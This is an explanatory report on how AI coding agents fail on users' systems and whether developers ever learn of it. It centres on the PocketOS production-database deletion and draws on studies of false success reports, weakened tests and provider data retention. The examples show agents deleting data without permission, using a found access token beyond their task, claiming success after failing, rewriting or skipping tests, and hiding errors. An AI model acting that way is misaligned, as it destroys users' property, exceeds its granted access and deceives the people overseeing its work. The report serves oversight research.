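# Unobserved failures of AI agents on users' own systems, and how far others can learn from them

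## How agents fail on users' systems, and who could correct the cause

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task by taking actions, such as running commands, editing files or calling online services. Programmers use agents to write and repair software, and companies connect them to databases, cloud accounts and internal tools. An agent's mistakes can damage the user's own system, for example by deleting a file or stopping a database from working. The company that could prevent the same mistake elsewhere is often not the one that suffers it, and may never hear of it. Whether these failures lead to safer agents depends on how much the people who can change the software learn about them.

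### What an agent does, and who controls which part

A language model on its own only produces text. It becomes an agent through a harness, the software that passes it instructions, runs the commands it issues and returns the results. Suppose a programmer asks an agent to fix a bug. The harness sends the model this request, along with standing rules (the "system prompt") and some of the project's files. The model outputs a command, such as one that lists the contents of a folder. The harness runs the command in the terminal, the text window through which programmers control a computer, and sends back the output. The model then issues another command, and this loop can continue for many rounds. Depending on the settings, the user must approve every command, some of them or none. Unless something confines it, a command runs with the user's own permissions, so the agent can delete whatever the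 user can delete. It can also use any access key it finds on the disk.

Four parties each control part of this. The model developer trains the model and can change how it tends to behave when something blocks it. The harness maker decides which commands need approval and which folders the agent can reach. The provider of the connected service (a cloud host, for example) decides what an access key permits and whether a customer can undo a deletion. The deployer, the person or organisation that runs the agent on its own systems, chooses the settings, stores the keys and keeps the backups.

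One company may hold two of these roles, but often separate firms hold them and work under contract. Cursor, a widely used coding tool, is a harness that runs models from several developers. When SpaceX bought Cursor in 2026, OpenAI announced that it would not supply the tool with future models, citing a custom agreement that it could cancel after a change of control. Two separately owned companies may therefore have to address a fault that arises between a model and a harness.

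Protections can be narrower than their names suggest. After a user complained that a Cursor agent had left its project and deleted the local Documents folder, a reply in the forum thread *Critical incident* explained that "External-File Protection" covered only the tools for editing and writing files, not deletion commands in the terminal. macOS had another layer that confined the agent, but Windows did not, and with automatic running switched on, the agent would run a destructive command without asking. The reply advised the user to switch that setting off, which was sound advice for one user, but only Cursor could extend the protection to terminal commands for everyone else.

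### The deletion of PocketOS's database

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage reservations, payments and customer records. On Friday 24 April 2026 it lost its production database, the live one those companies depended on. The fullest account is *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, which PocketOS's founder, Crane, posted on X the next day.

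By his account, a Cursor agent running Claude Opus 4.6, then Anthropic's flagship model, was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a test version of the software. It encountered a credential mismatch (login details that did not agree) and tried to fix it by deleting a volume, a block of storage at PocketOS's cloud host, Railway. This required an API token, a string of characters that authorizes one program to send commands to another. The agent found one in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created that token to add and remove web domains, but Railway accepted it for every operation, including deleting volumes. The agent sent a single request, and Railway's system deleted the volume in nine seconds, without a confirmation step. This deleted the production database, which was stored on the volume, along with its backups.

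The logged request is strong evidence of what the agent did, and Railway has confirmed it. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway employee Abdelwahab reproduced the same command and agreed that the agent had found the token on the user's machine. Why the agent did it is much less certain. When Crane later asked it to explain, it produced a text stating that it had guessed the deletion would affect staging only. Futurism cautioned that Crane's account leans heavily on this self-diagnosis. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* pointed out that a model generates such a text from patterns in its training data and from the current conversation. The "confession" is therefore weak evidence of why the agent acted.

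Later retellings changed what triggered the deletion. The AI-generated summary in the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) attributes it to a misinterpreted task, and the Freedom of the Press Foundation wrote that the developer had given the model access to the production environment. By both the founder's and Railway's accounts, nobody deliberately gave the agent the key. A company that deliberately grants such access can stop granting it, but a company whose agent finds a forgotten key needs keys with narrower permissions, or a harness that keeps the agent away from them.

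Accounts of the loss also differ. Crane first wrote that PocketOS had fallen back on a three-month-old copy, and that rental companies could not identify the customers arriving on Saturday morning. The Indian Express' *'No warning, no confirmation'* reported that gaps remained, and Techzine reported that PocketOS could not fully recover the data from recent months. But on Sunday Crane announced that Railway had recovered the data, in a post reproduced in Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026). Abdelwahab also wrote that the customer had all its data back. Railway keeps separate off-site copies for disaster recovery, and the deletion had made the ordinary backups look unavailable to the customer. Since the two parties with direct knowledge agree, PocketOS was probably seriously disrupted for about two days but did not permanently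 lose its database.

Several parties could have broken the chain, at different points:

| Step | Who could have prevented it, and how | Change announced afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| The agent met an obstacle and moved to delete storage without asking | Anthropic, by training the model to stop and ask; Cursor, by demanding approval for destructive commands | None in that week's coverage |
| The agent used a token from an unrelated file | Cursor, by limiting what the agent can read; PocketOS, by keeping the token elsewhere | None in that week's coverage |
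| The token permitted deletion | Railway, by offering narrower tokens or a clear warning; PocketOS, by choosing a narrower one | Railway said it would look again at how users create tokens |
| Railway's system deleted the volume at once | Railway, by delaying deletion | A 48-hour period in which the customer can undo it |
| The backups disappeared from the customer's view | Railway, by handling them separately; PocketOS, by keeping a copy with another provider | Railway now delays the deletion of backups as well |

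Crane says that in the first row's incident, both Cursor's standing rules and PocketOS's project rules included instructions to avoid destructive actions. He concluded that such rules are "advisory, not enforcing" and that real barriers belong in the connected service. He does not say in his post whether PocketOS had set Cursor to ask before running commands, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of the first step a different setting would have prevented.

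Railway and its customer also disagree about the third row. The founder wrote that every Railway token was in effect all-powerful. Abdelwahab answered that tokens limited to one workspace or one project already existed and that this token had the widest scope, though he conceded that the process of creating it had not made the choice obvious. A token limited to the staging environment would have protected production. But none of the ordinary tokens that Railway describes is limited to a single kind of operation, and PocketOS wanted the token only for managing domains.

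PocketOS discovered the loss itself. The request looked like any other authenticated command to Railway's system, and the company learned it was a mistake when PocketOS's founder told it so publicly on X, within ten minutes. More than thirty hours later, he still had no answer about recovery. *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026) reports that Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, confirmed that his team restored the data thirty minutes after connecting with the founder. By then the founder had published a long post on the incident, which eventually drew more than 6.8 million views. The publicity plausibly sped up the recovery, but the record is unclear, because the founder quotes an early reply from Cooper in the post and also complains that Cooper had not responded.

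The founder's post is the only publicly traceable way that Cursor and Anthropic could have learned about the deletion. Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from either company about its part in the deletion, and Leib had asked both for comment but reported no reply. Either company may have examined the session privately, but other users had no way of knowing what it found.

### When a failure counts as unobserved

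A failure is unobserved if no one who could correct its cause in the model, the harness or a connected service ever learns of it, whether or not the user noticed it. The definition leaves out the deployer because any changes it makes, such as PocketOS moving its tokens or rewriting its project rules, protect only its own systems. Late discovery counts, so a harness maker that finds the failure in old records a year later has observed it. One informed party is enough, so the PocketOS deletion is an observed failure because Railway learned of it, even if no one at Anthropic ever looked into the model's part. When a failure has several causes, it therefore helps to ask which of them became known to someone who could correct them.

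Three other terms are easy to confuse with *unobserved*. A failure is *unnoticed* if the user does not know of it, *unreported* if the user knows but tells no one, and *ignored* if the maker hears of it and does nothing. Unnoticed and unreported failures are often unobserved too, but the harness maker may detect them through telemetry, the data that software automatically sends from the user's system to its maker. An ignored failure is never unobserved, because someone able to correct it knew of it, so better detection would not help.

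A report can also sit unread. The forum user positron, in *Executes commands without permission*, told Cursor in 2025 that its agent had run commands and deleted a file without authorisation. The reply apologised for only just having seen the report, then asked which commands had run and for an ID to look up the session. Unless Cursor's own data had already revealed the fault, the failure remained unobserved until someone at the company read the report, and even then the company did not yet understand it.

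The definition is hardest to apply when a user notices the damage, restores a backup and moves on. Another Cursor user did almost this, but also reported the deletion on the forum. The post, *Latest update reset settings around deletion, Cursor deleted files*, describes an agent that deleted a file without asking, after an update had apparently switched the approval setting from "Ask Every Time" to a looser one. The "undo all" button did not bring the file back, so the user recovered it with git, a program that keeps earlier versions of files.

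If the user had skipped that last step, the harm would have been the same few minutes of annoyance, and the file would still have been restored. Under the definition, however, the failure would count as unobserved unless Cursor had found it by other means. Restoring the file did not fix the setting. If an update really had reset people's approval preferences, other users were exposed to the same surprise, and only Cursor could have corrected the setting for all of them.

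### From a failure to a fix

*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes how failures become public through incident databases, which collect reports of harm involving AI. It presents the path as a funnel with six filters. The harm must occur and be detectable (detection), someone must recognise it as an AI failure (attribution), and a record of it must be made and survive (recording). The record must then reach a person who reports it (disclosure), the database must pick up the report (capture), and the report must fit the database's definition of an incident (scope). An event must pass every filter, so the losses compound.

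The PocketOS deletion reached the AI Incident Database, whose *Cursor* page lists it as incident 1469 and names Cursor as the developer. It is the kind of case that Mengesha and colleagues judge most likely to be included, with acute, dramatic and unmistakably AI-related harm to a vocal, English-speaking victim. A deleted file that its owner restores within minutes has almost none of these features.

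A database entry, however, corrects nothing by itself, and a company can repair a fault that no database has recorded. For the question of who learns from a failure, the path has to lead to a party able to make a fix, and the stages change accordingly:

- **Detection.** The user, or software acting for the user or a vendor, notices that something went wrong.
- **Attribution.** Someone traces the damage to the agent and, ideally, to the model, the harness or the connected service.
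- **Recording.** The evidence survives, above all the transcript, the record of the session with its messages, commands and results.
- **Disclosure.** The user or an automatic system passes that evidence on.
- **Capture.** It arrives with a team that has the power to change the relevant part.
- **Scope.** That team accepts the problem as its own, and does not set it aside as a user's error or another vendor's fault.
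- **Understanding.** The team works out the cause well enough to know what would prevent a repeat.
- **Action.** It makes the change.

The last two stages have no counterpart in the original six, and the handling of a failure can stall at either. In positron's case, the request for a session ID belongs to the understanding stage. At the scope stage, the party whose fault is easiest to isolate has an advantage. Railway could identify one outdated entry point in its system and repair it within days. It is less clear who should explain why the model went ahead with a deletion instead of asking for help, since Anthropic trained the model and Cursor wrote many of the rules it worked under.

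### The hope that small failures teach

Many people who deploy agents, and many who build them, accept a certain number of mishaps in the expectation that the technology will improve through them. Crane appealed to something similar when he wrote: "We will not be the last unless this gets airtime." There is a respectable precedent. Mengesha and colleagues observe that systematic monitoring of incidents has driven safety improvements in aviation, nuclear power and health care, while adding that AI lacks the institutions for consistent reporting. As an argument, the hope runs as follows:

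1. Small failures of agents are frequent.
2. People able to correct the causes see them.
3. Those people understand what went wrong.
4. Their understanding leads to fixes.
5. The fixes spread to other products and users who face the same danger.

If all five hold, widespread use should make agents safer before the worst failures arrive. Each can fail while the others stand.

The first premise is the easiest to believe. Sutter, in *Poll*, wrote that he regularly hears from people across companies and industries whose agents have deleted production data or acted after being explicitly told not to. These anecdotes support the view that such failures recur, but they don't give a rate because they include no count of the sessions in which nothing went wrong. The premise would be false for failures that are rare and severe from the start, because there would be no small cases to learn from.

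The second fails when an agent damages something that nobody opens for months, or when a user repairs the damage and tells no one. The third can fail even when the incident is public, as with the PocketOS deletion, where accounts of the trigger conflict. The fourth fails when nobody fixes a known weakness. According to the founder, Railway's customers had been asking for more narrowly scoped tokens for years. Railway disputes part of his description but accepts that its token process led users towards more access than they needed.

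Evidence on the fifth premise points both ways. Some of Railway's other customers learned from the case. In *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, a thread that sungkhum started on the company's forum, one customer reported adding another layer of backup after reading the founder's post. But Railway already had the safeguard that would have saved PocketOS. A person who deleted a volume through the website had 48 hours to cancel the deletion, while the entry point that the agent used had no such delay until that week.

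The general danger was already known. Fortune (2025) reported that in July 2025 an agent from the software platform Replit wiped a database with records on more than 1,200 executives, during a freeze meant to prevent any change. Nine months later a different harness, connected to a different service, destroyed another company's live data. The second case suggests that a widely publicised failure at one company had not led to effective barriers at others, though it does not prove that Replit itself learned nothing from the first.

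The argument also assumes, though its five steps don't state it, that small failures have the same causes as large ones. The PocketOS case gives some support for this. If the volume had held only test data, the same search for a token and the same unconfirmed request would have exposed the same weaknesses while doing almost no harm, but the founder would have had little reason to write to anyone.

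## Failures that go unnoticed or are blamed on something else

PocketOS's founder could publicise the deletion because he saw the damage and could trace it to the agent. Many users of agents don't notice a failure or can't trace it to the agent. An agent may report a half-done job as finished, skip a test, or change a file unrelated to the task, and the user may never check. Or the user may see the damage, perhaps weeks later, and blame a colleague, an outside service or their own instructions. Either way, the user never considers whether to report an agent failure.

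An agent's failure can leave very little for the user to notice. Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, paraphrase a Reddit user whose agent was supposed to update 15 files and reported that it had. The user later discovered that it had missed one, which contained a function that nothing called. An uncalled function need not produce an error message, so the program can run normally without doing what the user asked for.

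### What programmers object to

The most detailed evidence on failures in everyday programming comes from *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026). It draws on 20,574 sessions from 1,639 repositories, which hold a project's code and the history of changes to it. The programmers had made these records public themselves. Of the sessions, 14,789 came from SpecStory, a tool that saves chat histories as files within a project, and 5,785 came from SWE-chat, a collection of logs from programmers who opted in. The sessions run from September 2024 to April 2026.

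The study counts a "misalignment" only when the programmer corrected the agent or objected in the conversation. If the programmer silently threw away the agent's work or repaired it by hand, the study doesn't count it. The language model GPT-5.4 read each session and proposed 29,896 episodes, quoting the session as evidence. In a second pass, it checked whether the quotations supported each claim and kept 16,118 episodes. Two human annotators reviewed 200 of these and accepted 93% as genuine.

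The agent broke an explicit constraint in 38.33% of the episodes, for instance by asking for confirmation after the programmer had told it not to. It misread what the programmer wanted in 26.95% and reported inaccurately on its own work in 22.58%. These shares overlap because an episode can have several labels. In one case of inaccurate reporting, a programmer asked the agent to verify that a task was complete, and it answered that all ten parts were in place. The programmer then tried the feature and got a database error because a column the feature needed did not exist.

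Most episodes did little lasting harm. Tang and colleagues classify 90.50% as taking up the programmer's effort and reducing their trust without damaging the system, and another 8.44% as damage that was easy to reverse. Only 11 episodes (0.07%) involved damage that was hard to reverse. But people were watching the agents. The conversation shows that someone resolved the problem in only 9.33% of episodes. In 91.49% of those, the programmer had to object first, while the agent corrected itself in 2.99%.

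The automated labels vary in accuracy. Two researchers labelled 100 episodes by hand and settled their disagreements. Measured against their labels, GPT-5.4 had an accuracy of 0.84 on the kind of failure, 0.72 on its cause and 0.64 on its severity (95% confidence interval 0.54 to 0.73). The researchers themselves had initially agreed on severity in only 71% of cases, so people find it hard to judge too. When Tang and colleagues repeated the analysis on 500 sessions with another model, Claude Opus 4.8, the two models differed mainly over whether to label a failure as wasted effort or reversible damage. Damage that was hard to reverse stayed below 2% under both. Such damage is therefore probably rare among the episodes programmers object to, but the figure of 90.50% is much less precise than two decimal places imply, and the true share of lasting damage could be many times 0.07%.

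Between February 2025 and April 2026, the number of episodes per user message fell. Broken constraints and inaccurate self-reporting made up a growing share of episodes, while the shares of faulty code and wrong diagnoses of the project fell. The share of broken constraints grew in both code editors and terminal tools. The share of inaccurate self-reporting also trended upwards in both, but neither trend is statistically significant. Part of the overall rise in inaccurate self-reporting may therefore come from the spread of terminal tools, where it accounts for 26.66% of episodes, compared with 20.36% in code editors.

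### What a count of objections leaves out

If the programmer with the missing database column had not tried the feature that day, the session would have ended with an announcement that all ten parts were complete. The study would then have recorded no episode, even though the failure would have been the same.

The number of objections depends on three quantities:

objections = failures × share that users notice × share of noticed failures to which they object

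Comparisons between types of failure can mislead when users notice one type more often than another. Suppose agents break 1,000 explicit instructions and make 1,000 false success reports, and users object to three quarters of the failures they notice. If users notice 80% of the broken instructions but only 20% of the false reports, the log will contain 600 objections to broken instructions and 150 to false reports. False reports would then seem a quarter as common as broken instructions, even though agents did both equally often. Trends are also ambiguous, because fewer objections per message could mean that agents improved or that users began to read less of what agents did.

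Tang and colleagues state this limit, and the candidates they rejected suggest what it leaves out. In 14.97% of the rejected records, or about 2,060, the extracting model had flagged an unrequested action as a problem, but the programmer showed no dissatisfaction. Some programmers were presumably happy with the extra work, but others may not have noticed it, and a chat log doesn't show which.

In *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) tried to count chatbot failures without relying on complaints, by having a language model label 100,000 ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. The user gave no overt sign of a problem in 79% of the failed conversations, and in 50% of those with more than one user message. Neither figure can be applied to agents, because the models were old, most of the conversations consisted of a single request, and a failure counted as "invisible"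 even if the user noticed the bad answer and left. Among the ten most common subjects, software development also had the strongest association with visible failures, perhaps because programmers can run the result and tend to argue.

Less experienced users appear to miss a much larger share of failures. *A paradox of AI fluency* (2026), which uses the same notion of invisibility, reports that 85.6% of failures were invisible among the least fluent users, compared with 22.1% among the highly fluent. Programmers who record and publish their agent sessions are probably closer to the highly fluent group, so their logs, which are also used to estimate unreported failures, may understate how much a less experienced user would miss.

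### False success reports measured against the real outcome

To find false success reports that no user noticed, a researcher needs tasks whose correct outcome is known in advance. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) used two existing collections of such tasks. In one of them, tau2-bench, an agent plays a customer service employee, and the benchmark checks whether the simulated company's records end up as they should. An agent may tell a customer that it has processed a refund when the records contain none.

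The tau2-bench data contained 9,876 runs by eight model families, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. Of these, 1,730 failed, and in 616 of the failures the agent ended by falsely claiming success. The share of failures that ended this way ranged from 13% to 79% across the model families. Advani identified the claims by searching the agent's last message for typical phrases, a method that agreed with human labels in 91.5% of 200 checked cases.

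The other collection, AppWorld, has agents operate simulated personal apps for email, payments and shopping. When an agent finishes, it records "success" or "fail" in a separate field, so the researcher does not have to interpret its prose. Agents recorded success in 1,425 (75.8%) of the 1,879 failed runs that had a verdict. This figure applies to older models, and Advani left out 3,120 runs in which the agent stopped without giving a verdict.

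| Task | Models | Evidence of the true outcome | Failed runs that ended in a claim of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline customer service (Advani) | Eight families | Simulated company's records | 45% |
| Retail customer service (Advani) | Eight families | Simulated company's records | 47% |
| Telecom customer service (Advani) | Eight families | Final state of the simulated system | 3% |
| Personal apps (Advani) | Four older families | Automatic checks of the apps' data | 75.8% |

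These percentages are shares of failed runs. Most runs in tau2-bench succeeded, so its 616 false claims amount to about 6% of all runs. The percentages also aren't comparable to the 22.58% that Tang and colleagues found, which is a share of the episodes that programmers objected to. The experiments show that when an agent fails, it often says that it succeeded, so the user can't rely on its closing message to tell success from failure. None of them measures how often a user gets a false success report in ordinary work.

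Newer models still seem to have this problem, at least when they control robots. In *RUIBench*, Bai, Zeng and colleagues (2026) gave 30 manipulation tasks, such as inserting a graphics card, to agents running models including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. An episode did not end when the robot reached the goal, so the agent had to judge whether it was done. A separate program determined success from the recorded movements, but the agent did not see the result. The agents frequently declared success despite observable failures.

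In the telecom tasks, the simulated customer could check the system's state independently, whereas in the airline and retail tasks only the agent could. Advani suggests that this independent check suppressed the false claims, but cautions that one such setting cannot prove it.

Giving the transcript to a second language model was a poor substitute for such a check. On tau2-bench, no tested combination of model and instructions scored above 0.65 at separating false successes from real ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The judging models tended to treat a confident closing message as evidence that the work was complete. Simple statistical classifiers trained on runs with known outcomes reached 0.83 on tasks outside their training data. A user who asks another chatbot to check the agent's work may therefore be wrongly told that it succeeded.

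### Damage blamed on something else

Coding agents sometimes write code in which errors go unnoticed. Columbia DAPLab, a university research group, built more than 15 applications with five coding agents and tools in 2025 and documented hundreds of failures. The agents repeatedly wrote code that caught an error and continued without telling the user. In a journal app, one agent put a placeholder where the access key for an outside AI service belonged, so the request for a summary of the day's entry failed and the app displayed a stock sentence about having had a good day. Someone using that app could easily conclude that the AI service writes bad summaries. The group reports that when such faults surface, their cause is very difficult to isolate, though it does not measure how long they stay hidden.

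An agent can also lead its user to blame the wrong thing for a failure. Tang and colleagues describe a programmer whose project would not build on Netlify, a web hosting service, because of warnings about particular source files. The agent said those files did not exist in the project and blamed outdated settings at Netlify. The programmer ran the build again and got the same errors about the same files. A less persistent user might have accepted the agent's explanation and blamed Netlify.

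Users may also blame themselves. When Mittal and colleagues asked 73 frequent users of agents what they would change after a failure, 36% of the longer-term measures from people who had experienced that failure were changes to their own instructions. Such changes are sensible and sometimes address the real cause. In Tang and colleagues' labels, 15.36% of episodes were due to ambiguous or incomplete instructions, but 36.49% were due to agents not following an instruction they had clearly received. A user who responds to the second kind of failure by deciding to word the request better next time has learned something practical, but sees no fault in the agent to report.

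Neither study measured how often users misidentify the cause, but indirect evidence suggests that it would be easy to do. The labelling model had access to the conversation, yet it could not determine the cause in 26.85% of the episodes that Tang and colleagues analysed. For inaccurate self-reporting, the share was 48.17%. A user who finds the damage later, without the transcript, has less evidence to work from.

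### Agent-written code without a label

Programmers who investigate an old fault usually start with the repository's history of commits, which are saved sets of changes, each with an author's name, a date and a short message. Some agents add themselves as co-author, so a later reader can see that an agent took part. Others don't, and programmers can often turn this credit off in those that do.

Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026), in *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity*, looked for traces of coding agents across GitHub, the main site for sharing code. More than 40% of the projects that showed some sign of agent use had none in their commits. The researchers suggest that programmers may commit the agent's work by hand or switch off the co-author line in the settings, and they note that some projects' instruction files forbid the agent to sign commits.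 Some of these projects may also have set up an agent and hardly used it. About 20% of projects with instruction or configuration files for an agent kept all of them out of the shared repository. Even a signed commit seldom includes the user's original request or shows how closely anyone supervised the work.

The follow-up, *Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026), examined 12,794 projects created after August 2025. By a conservative estimate, 71.83% of them used coding agents, compared with 26.46% of older projects. Signing was somewhat more common than before, but about 27% of the new projects with agent files had no commit the researchers could attribute to an agent. With adoption this high, a missing signature is weak evidence that a person wrote the code.

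### A weakened test and a fault two months later

A single small change can involve all of these difficulties. In a hypothetical example, an online shop's software includes a test, a short program that automatically checks other code, to ensure that a refund never exceeds what the customer paid. In March a programmer asks an agent to get a set of failing tests to pass. The agent rewrites the refund test so that it only checks whether a refund takes place, then reports that all tests now pass, which is literally true. Mittal and colleagues paraphrase a similar account from a Cursor user who asked for failing tests to pass and found that the agent had marked them to be skipped.

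In May a colleague changes how the shop handles discounts and makes a mistake. Customers who return discounted goods now get the full price back. The original test would have caught the error, but the weakened one passes. Weeks later an accountant notices that refunds are too high.

The team searches the history for the change that introduced the fault and correctly traces it to the colleague's commit from May. They repair the calculation and close the matter. They do not discover that the agent removed the safeguard against this mistake in March, because searching for the first faulty version of the code does not reveal missing safeguards.

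Several people could still make the connection, each with a piece missing:

- **The programmer who ran the session** might remember it, if they ever read the changed test. Memory is unreliable here. Asked to recall a failure without prompting, only 36 of Mittal and colleagues' 73 participants described a specific one, and their answers covered 14 of 23 kinds. When they read concrete scenarios, at least one person had experienced every kind.
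- **The colleague** could ask why no test caught the mistake and look up the history of the refund test. A careful team does this after a serious fault. If the March commit carries only the programmer's name, however, the change looks like a decision that the programmer made.
- **The harness maker**, if it holds the transcript, could see that the agent rewrote a test and then announced success. It would have to recognise the problem from the edit alone, because it has no view of the refunds in May.
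- **The model developer** would face the same gap, and when another company makes the harness it may not have the transcript at all.

Only the shop has access to both the consequence and, possibly, the session that led to it. It has the best chance of connecting them if it kept the transcript beside the code, as SpecStory's users do, because a search for the name of the refund test would then find the March conversation. Without the transcript, the team can establish that someone weakened the test but not that an agent did so unasked, and the agent's part in the failure will probably never be known.

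### Whether the worst failures escape notice

One could fairly object that the failures people most want to prevent are hard to miss. A company that loses its live database finds out when its customers can no longer work. The hard-to-reverse episodes in Tang and colleagues' data also support this. In one, the agent repeatedly made changes that recreated, or threatened to recreate, a cloud service's store of user accounts, and the programmer protested that it had destroyed users' data. On this view, mainly subtle failures go unnoticed, and someone at least has the chance to report the gravest ones.

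That is probably right when an agent destroys things in daily use. It is less convincing for an archive or a backup that nobody opens until it is needed, and it does not cover serious failures that destroy nothing. Mittal and colleagues had participants rate 23 kinds of failure for severity and for how easy they would be to notice. The kinds rated more severe tended to be rated harder to notice (a rank correlation of −0.61). Bypassing a security control was rated among the most severe and also as hard to notice.

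These are opinions about short written scenarios, with 14 to 17 people rating each kind of failure, so they do not measure what users detect. Participants may also have rated some failures as severe because they seemed hidden. But the pattern is plausible for security, because software usually keeps working after an agent switches off a protection, and the owner of a copied customer list still has the original. In the study, 5 of 17 raters said they had experienced an agent bypassing a security control, and 1 of 14 said they had experienced one exposing information. These numbers may be low because such failures are rare or because most of the people affected never found out.

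## What agent developers can and cannot see

Even if the user misses a failure, the model developer or the harness maker can still find it in its own data. When an agent uses a hosted model, which runs on a provider's servers, its commands come from those servers and much of their output returns there. The provider can therefore see more of what the agent does on someone else's computer than people often assume. But the provider may have deleted its copy, may lack permission to read it, may have nobody looking for mistakes, or may be unable to tell from the record that anything went wrong. Collecting more data would solve only some of these problems.

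### What leaves the user's computer

*What data do coding agents send, and where to?*, by the security firm Chaser Systems, describes network traffic that the firm intercepted and decrypted from seven coding tools between July and September 2025. Each tool did the same tasks, such as adding a leaderboard to a small game. Anthropic's Claude Code sent a request for every prompt and every tool use, and each request contained the entire session so far. Google's Gemini CLI also re-sent the whole chat, along with the results of its commands. OpenAI's Codex CLI repeated less, but it also contacted OpenAI's servers once per prompt or command.

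Suppose a programmer asks an agent to clear old test output from a project. The agent lists the folders, assumes that one called "exports" contains test output, and deletes it. The folder held the only copy of some reports for a customer. The deletion command prints nothing when it works, and the agent tells the programmer that the project is tidy. The programmer discovers the loss a week later.

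By then, the provider's servers have handled the programmer's request, the list of folders, the command, the empty result and the closing message. They never received the reports, because the agent didn't open them, and nothing they did receive indicates that no other copy existed. When the agent runs a script that was already on the computer, the servers receive even less. They get only the script's name and whatever it prints, even if it deletes a thousand files.

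Telemetry is sent separately and contains much less. As of 26 May 2026, according to Anthropic's *Data usage*, Claude Code's telemetry covers response times, reliability and patterns of use, but not code or file paths. Chaser Systems captured one telemetry event, which recorded that the agent had used its folder-listing tool, that the call took six milliseconds, and that it succeeded. A deletion that ran without an error would presumably also be recorded as a success. Gemini CLI also sent telemetry by default when used with a free access key, with an entry for each tool call.

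That a company "can see" the deletion may therefore mean that data about it exists on the company's servers, that the company keeps the data, that someone there may examine it, or that the data reveals the mistake. With a hosted model, the data always exists on the servers for at least a moment. What happens to it afterwards depends on how the programmer accesses the model.

### The same deletion under five arrangements

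The provider keeps the most data when the user has a **consumer account**. If the programmer uses Claude Code on a personal Pro plan, Anthropic is both the model developer and the harness maker. It keeps the session for five years if the user lets it use the data to improve its models, and for 30 days otherwise. In the first case, the session may become training data without anyone finding the mistake in it, since a session that ends with a tidy project and no complaint may well look successful.

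On a **business account**, Anthropic normally keeps Claude Code sessions for 30 days and does not train its generative models on them unless the customer chooses to provide them. Some customers have zero data retention, a contract term that bars the provider from storing inputs and outputs after processing them. Anthropic's *Zero data retention*, as it stood on 27 November 2026, makes exceptions for legal duties and for misuse, and allows the company to keep a session flagged for a policy violation for up to two years. An honest mistake with a folder would ordinarily fall under neither exception. Anthropic also keeps the results of its safety classifiers, which are programs that check sessions for signs of misuse. According to *API and data retention*, the term does not cover usage statistics if the customer has switched on metrics logging. OpenAI makes a similar promise to eligible customers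 in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026).

The customer, however, may still have records the provider has discarded. By default, Claude Code stores transcripts in plain text on the user's computer for 30 days, so a programmer who notices after a week that the folder is missing can probably find the command that deleted it. Nobody at Anthropic will see that transcript unless the programmer sends it. After some sessions, Claude Code displays a request to let Anthropic look at the transcript, but organisations with zero data retention never receive this request. The zero-retention term also covers only the organisation's own account, so it does not apply to sessions where an employee signs in with a personal account.

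When the programmer reaches the model through **another company's cloud**, the service they chose determines who processes the data. An earlier version of Anthropic's *API and data retention*, from March 2026, names the cloud provider as the data processor (the company that handles the data on the customer's behalf) for Amazon Bedrock. It names Anthropic as the processor for Microsoft Foundry and for a separate service on Amazon's cloud. Google Cloud offers Claude under both arrangements, so a company that knows only that it uses Claude through Google can't tell which of the two holds its sessions.

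Claude Code also turns off its telemetry, error reports and feedback reports by default when it runs through these clouds. It still sends ratings from short satisfaction surveys and checks website names against a safety list before fetching pages. In the Bedrock case, Anthropic would have made both the model and the harness that deleted the folder, but by default it would have no record of the deletion.

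With a **third-party harness**, the session passes through another company before it reaches the model's developer. Chaser Systems tested Junie, a coding agent from the software company JetBrains, with a Claude model selected. Junie sent every prompt to JetBrains' servers and none directly to Anthropic. JetBrains could therefore receive the whole session, while Anthropic received requests from JetBrains. What each company keeps depends on its contracts and, at JetBrains, partly on a setting that allows it to collect full conversations. Cursor seems to have kept some record too, since it asked the user who reported unauthorised commands for an ID to look up the session.

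The model developer may also struggle to reconstruct what an agent did across several requests. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that the company has no reliable way to group requests to its API, the service through which other companies' software uses its models, into agent sessions. The harness maker is better placed to learn the outcome, because its software can record whether the user approved the command beforehand or pressed "undo" afterwards. The harness maker chooses whether to have the software send back that information.

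An **open-weight model run locally** sends its developer nothing. The programmer has downloaded the published weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), so no request has to leave the computer. The harness may still send telemetry to its maker. If the programmer rents the same model from a hosting company, that company receives the session, but the developer still doesn't.

When the programmer goes looking after a week, these records remain outside their own company:

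| Arrangement | Model developer | Harness maker |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code on a consumer account | Has the session | Same company |
| Claude Code with zero data retention | Has no session unless its systems flagged it or the law required it | Same company; may have usage statistics |
| Claude Code through Amazon Bedrock | Has no session; Amazon may have one, depending on the customer's settings | Same company; has no telemetry by default |
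| Junie with a Claude model | Depends on its contract with JetBrains | Received the session; may have kept it |
| Open-weight model on the programmer's computer | Has nothing | Has telemetry if the harness sends any |

### Permission to look and someone to do it

A stored transcript helps only if someone is allowed to read it and has a reason to. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) lists the obstacles that practitioners face, drawing on three workshops and 87 papers. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology published the report in March 2026 as NIST AI 800-4. Because it collects opinions and published arguments, it does not show how much each obstacle matters in practice.

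Several of its entries closely match the case of the deleted folder. Developers, hosts and providers each have only partial information. Activity logs may contain personal data that a company cannot legally share without consent, and its privacy promises to business customers may block sharing even where the law allows it. Employers do not always know which AI tools their staff use on personal devices. One workshop participant was unsure what anyone should do when a monitoring system detects something odd. Rao and colleagues also cite the worry that people cannot keep up with the speed and complexity of what they are meant to monitor.

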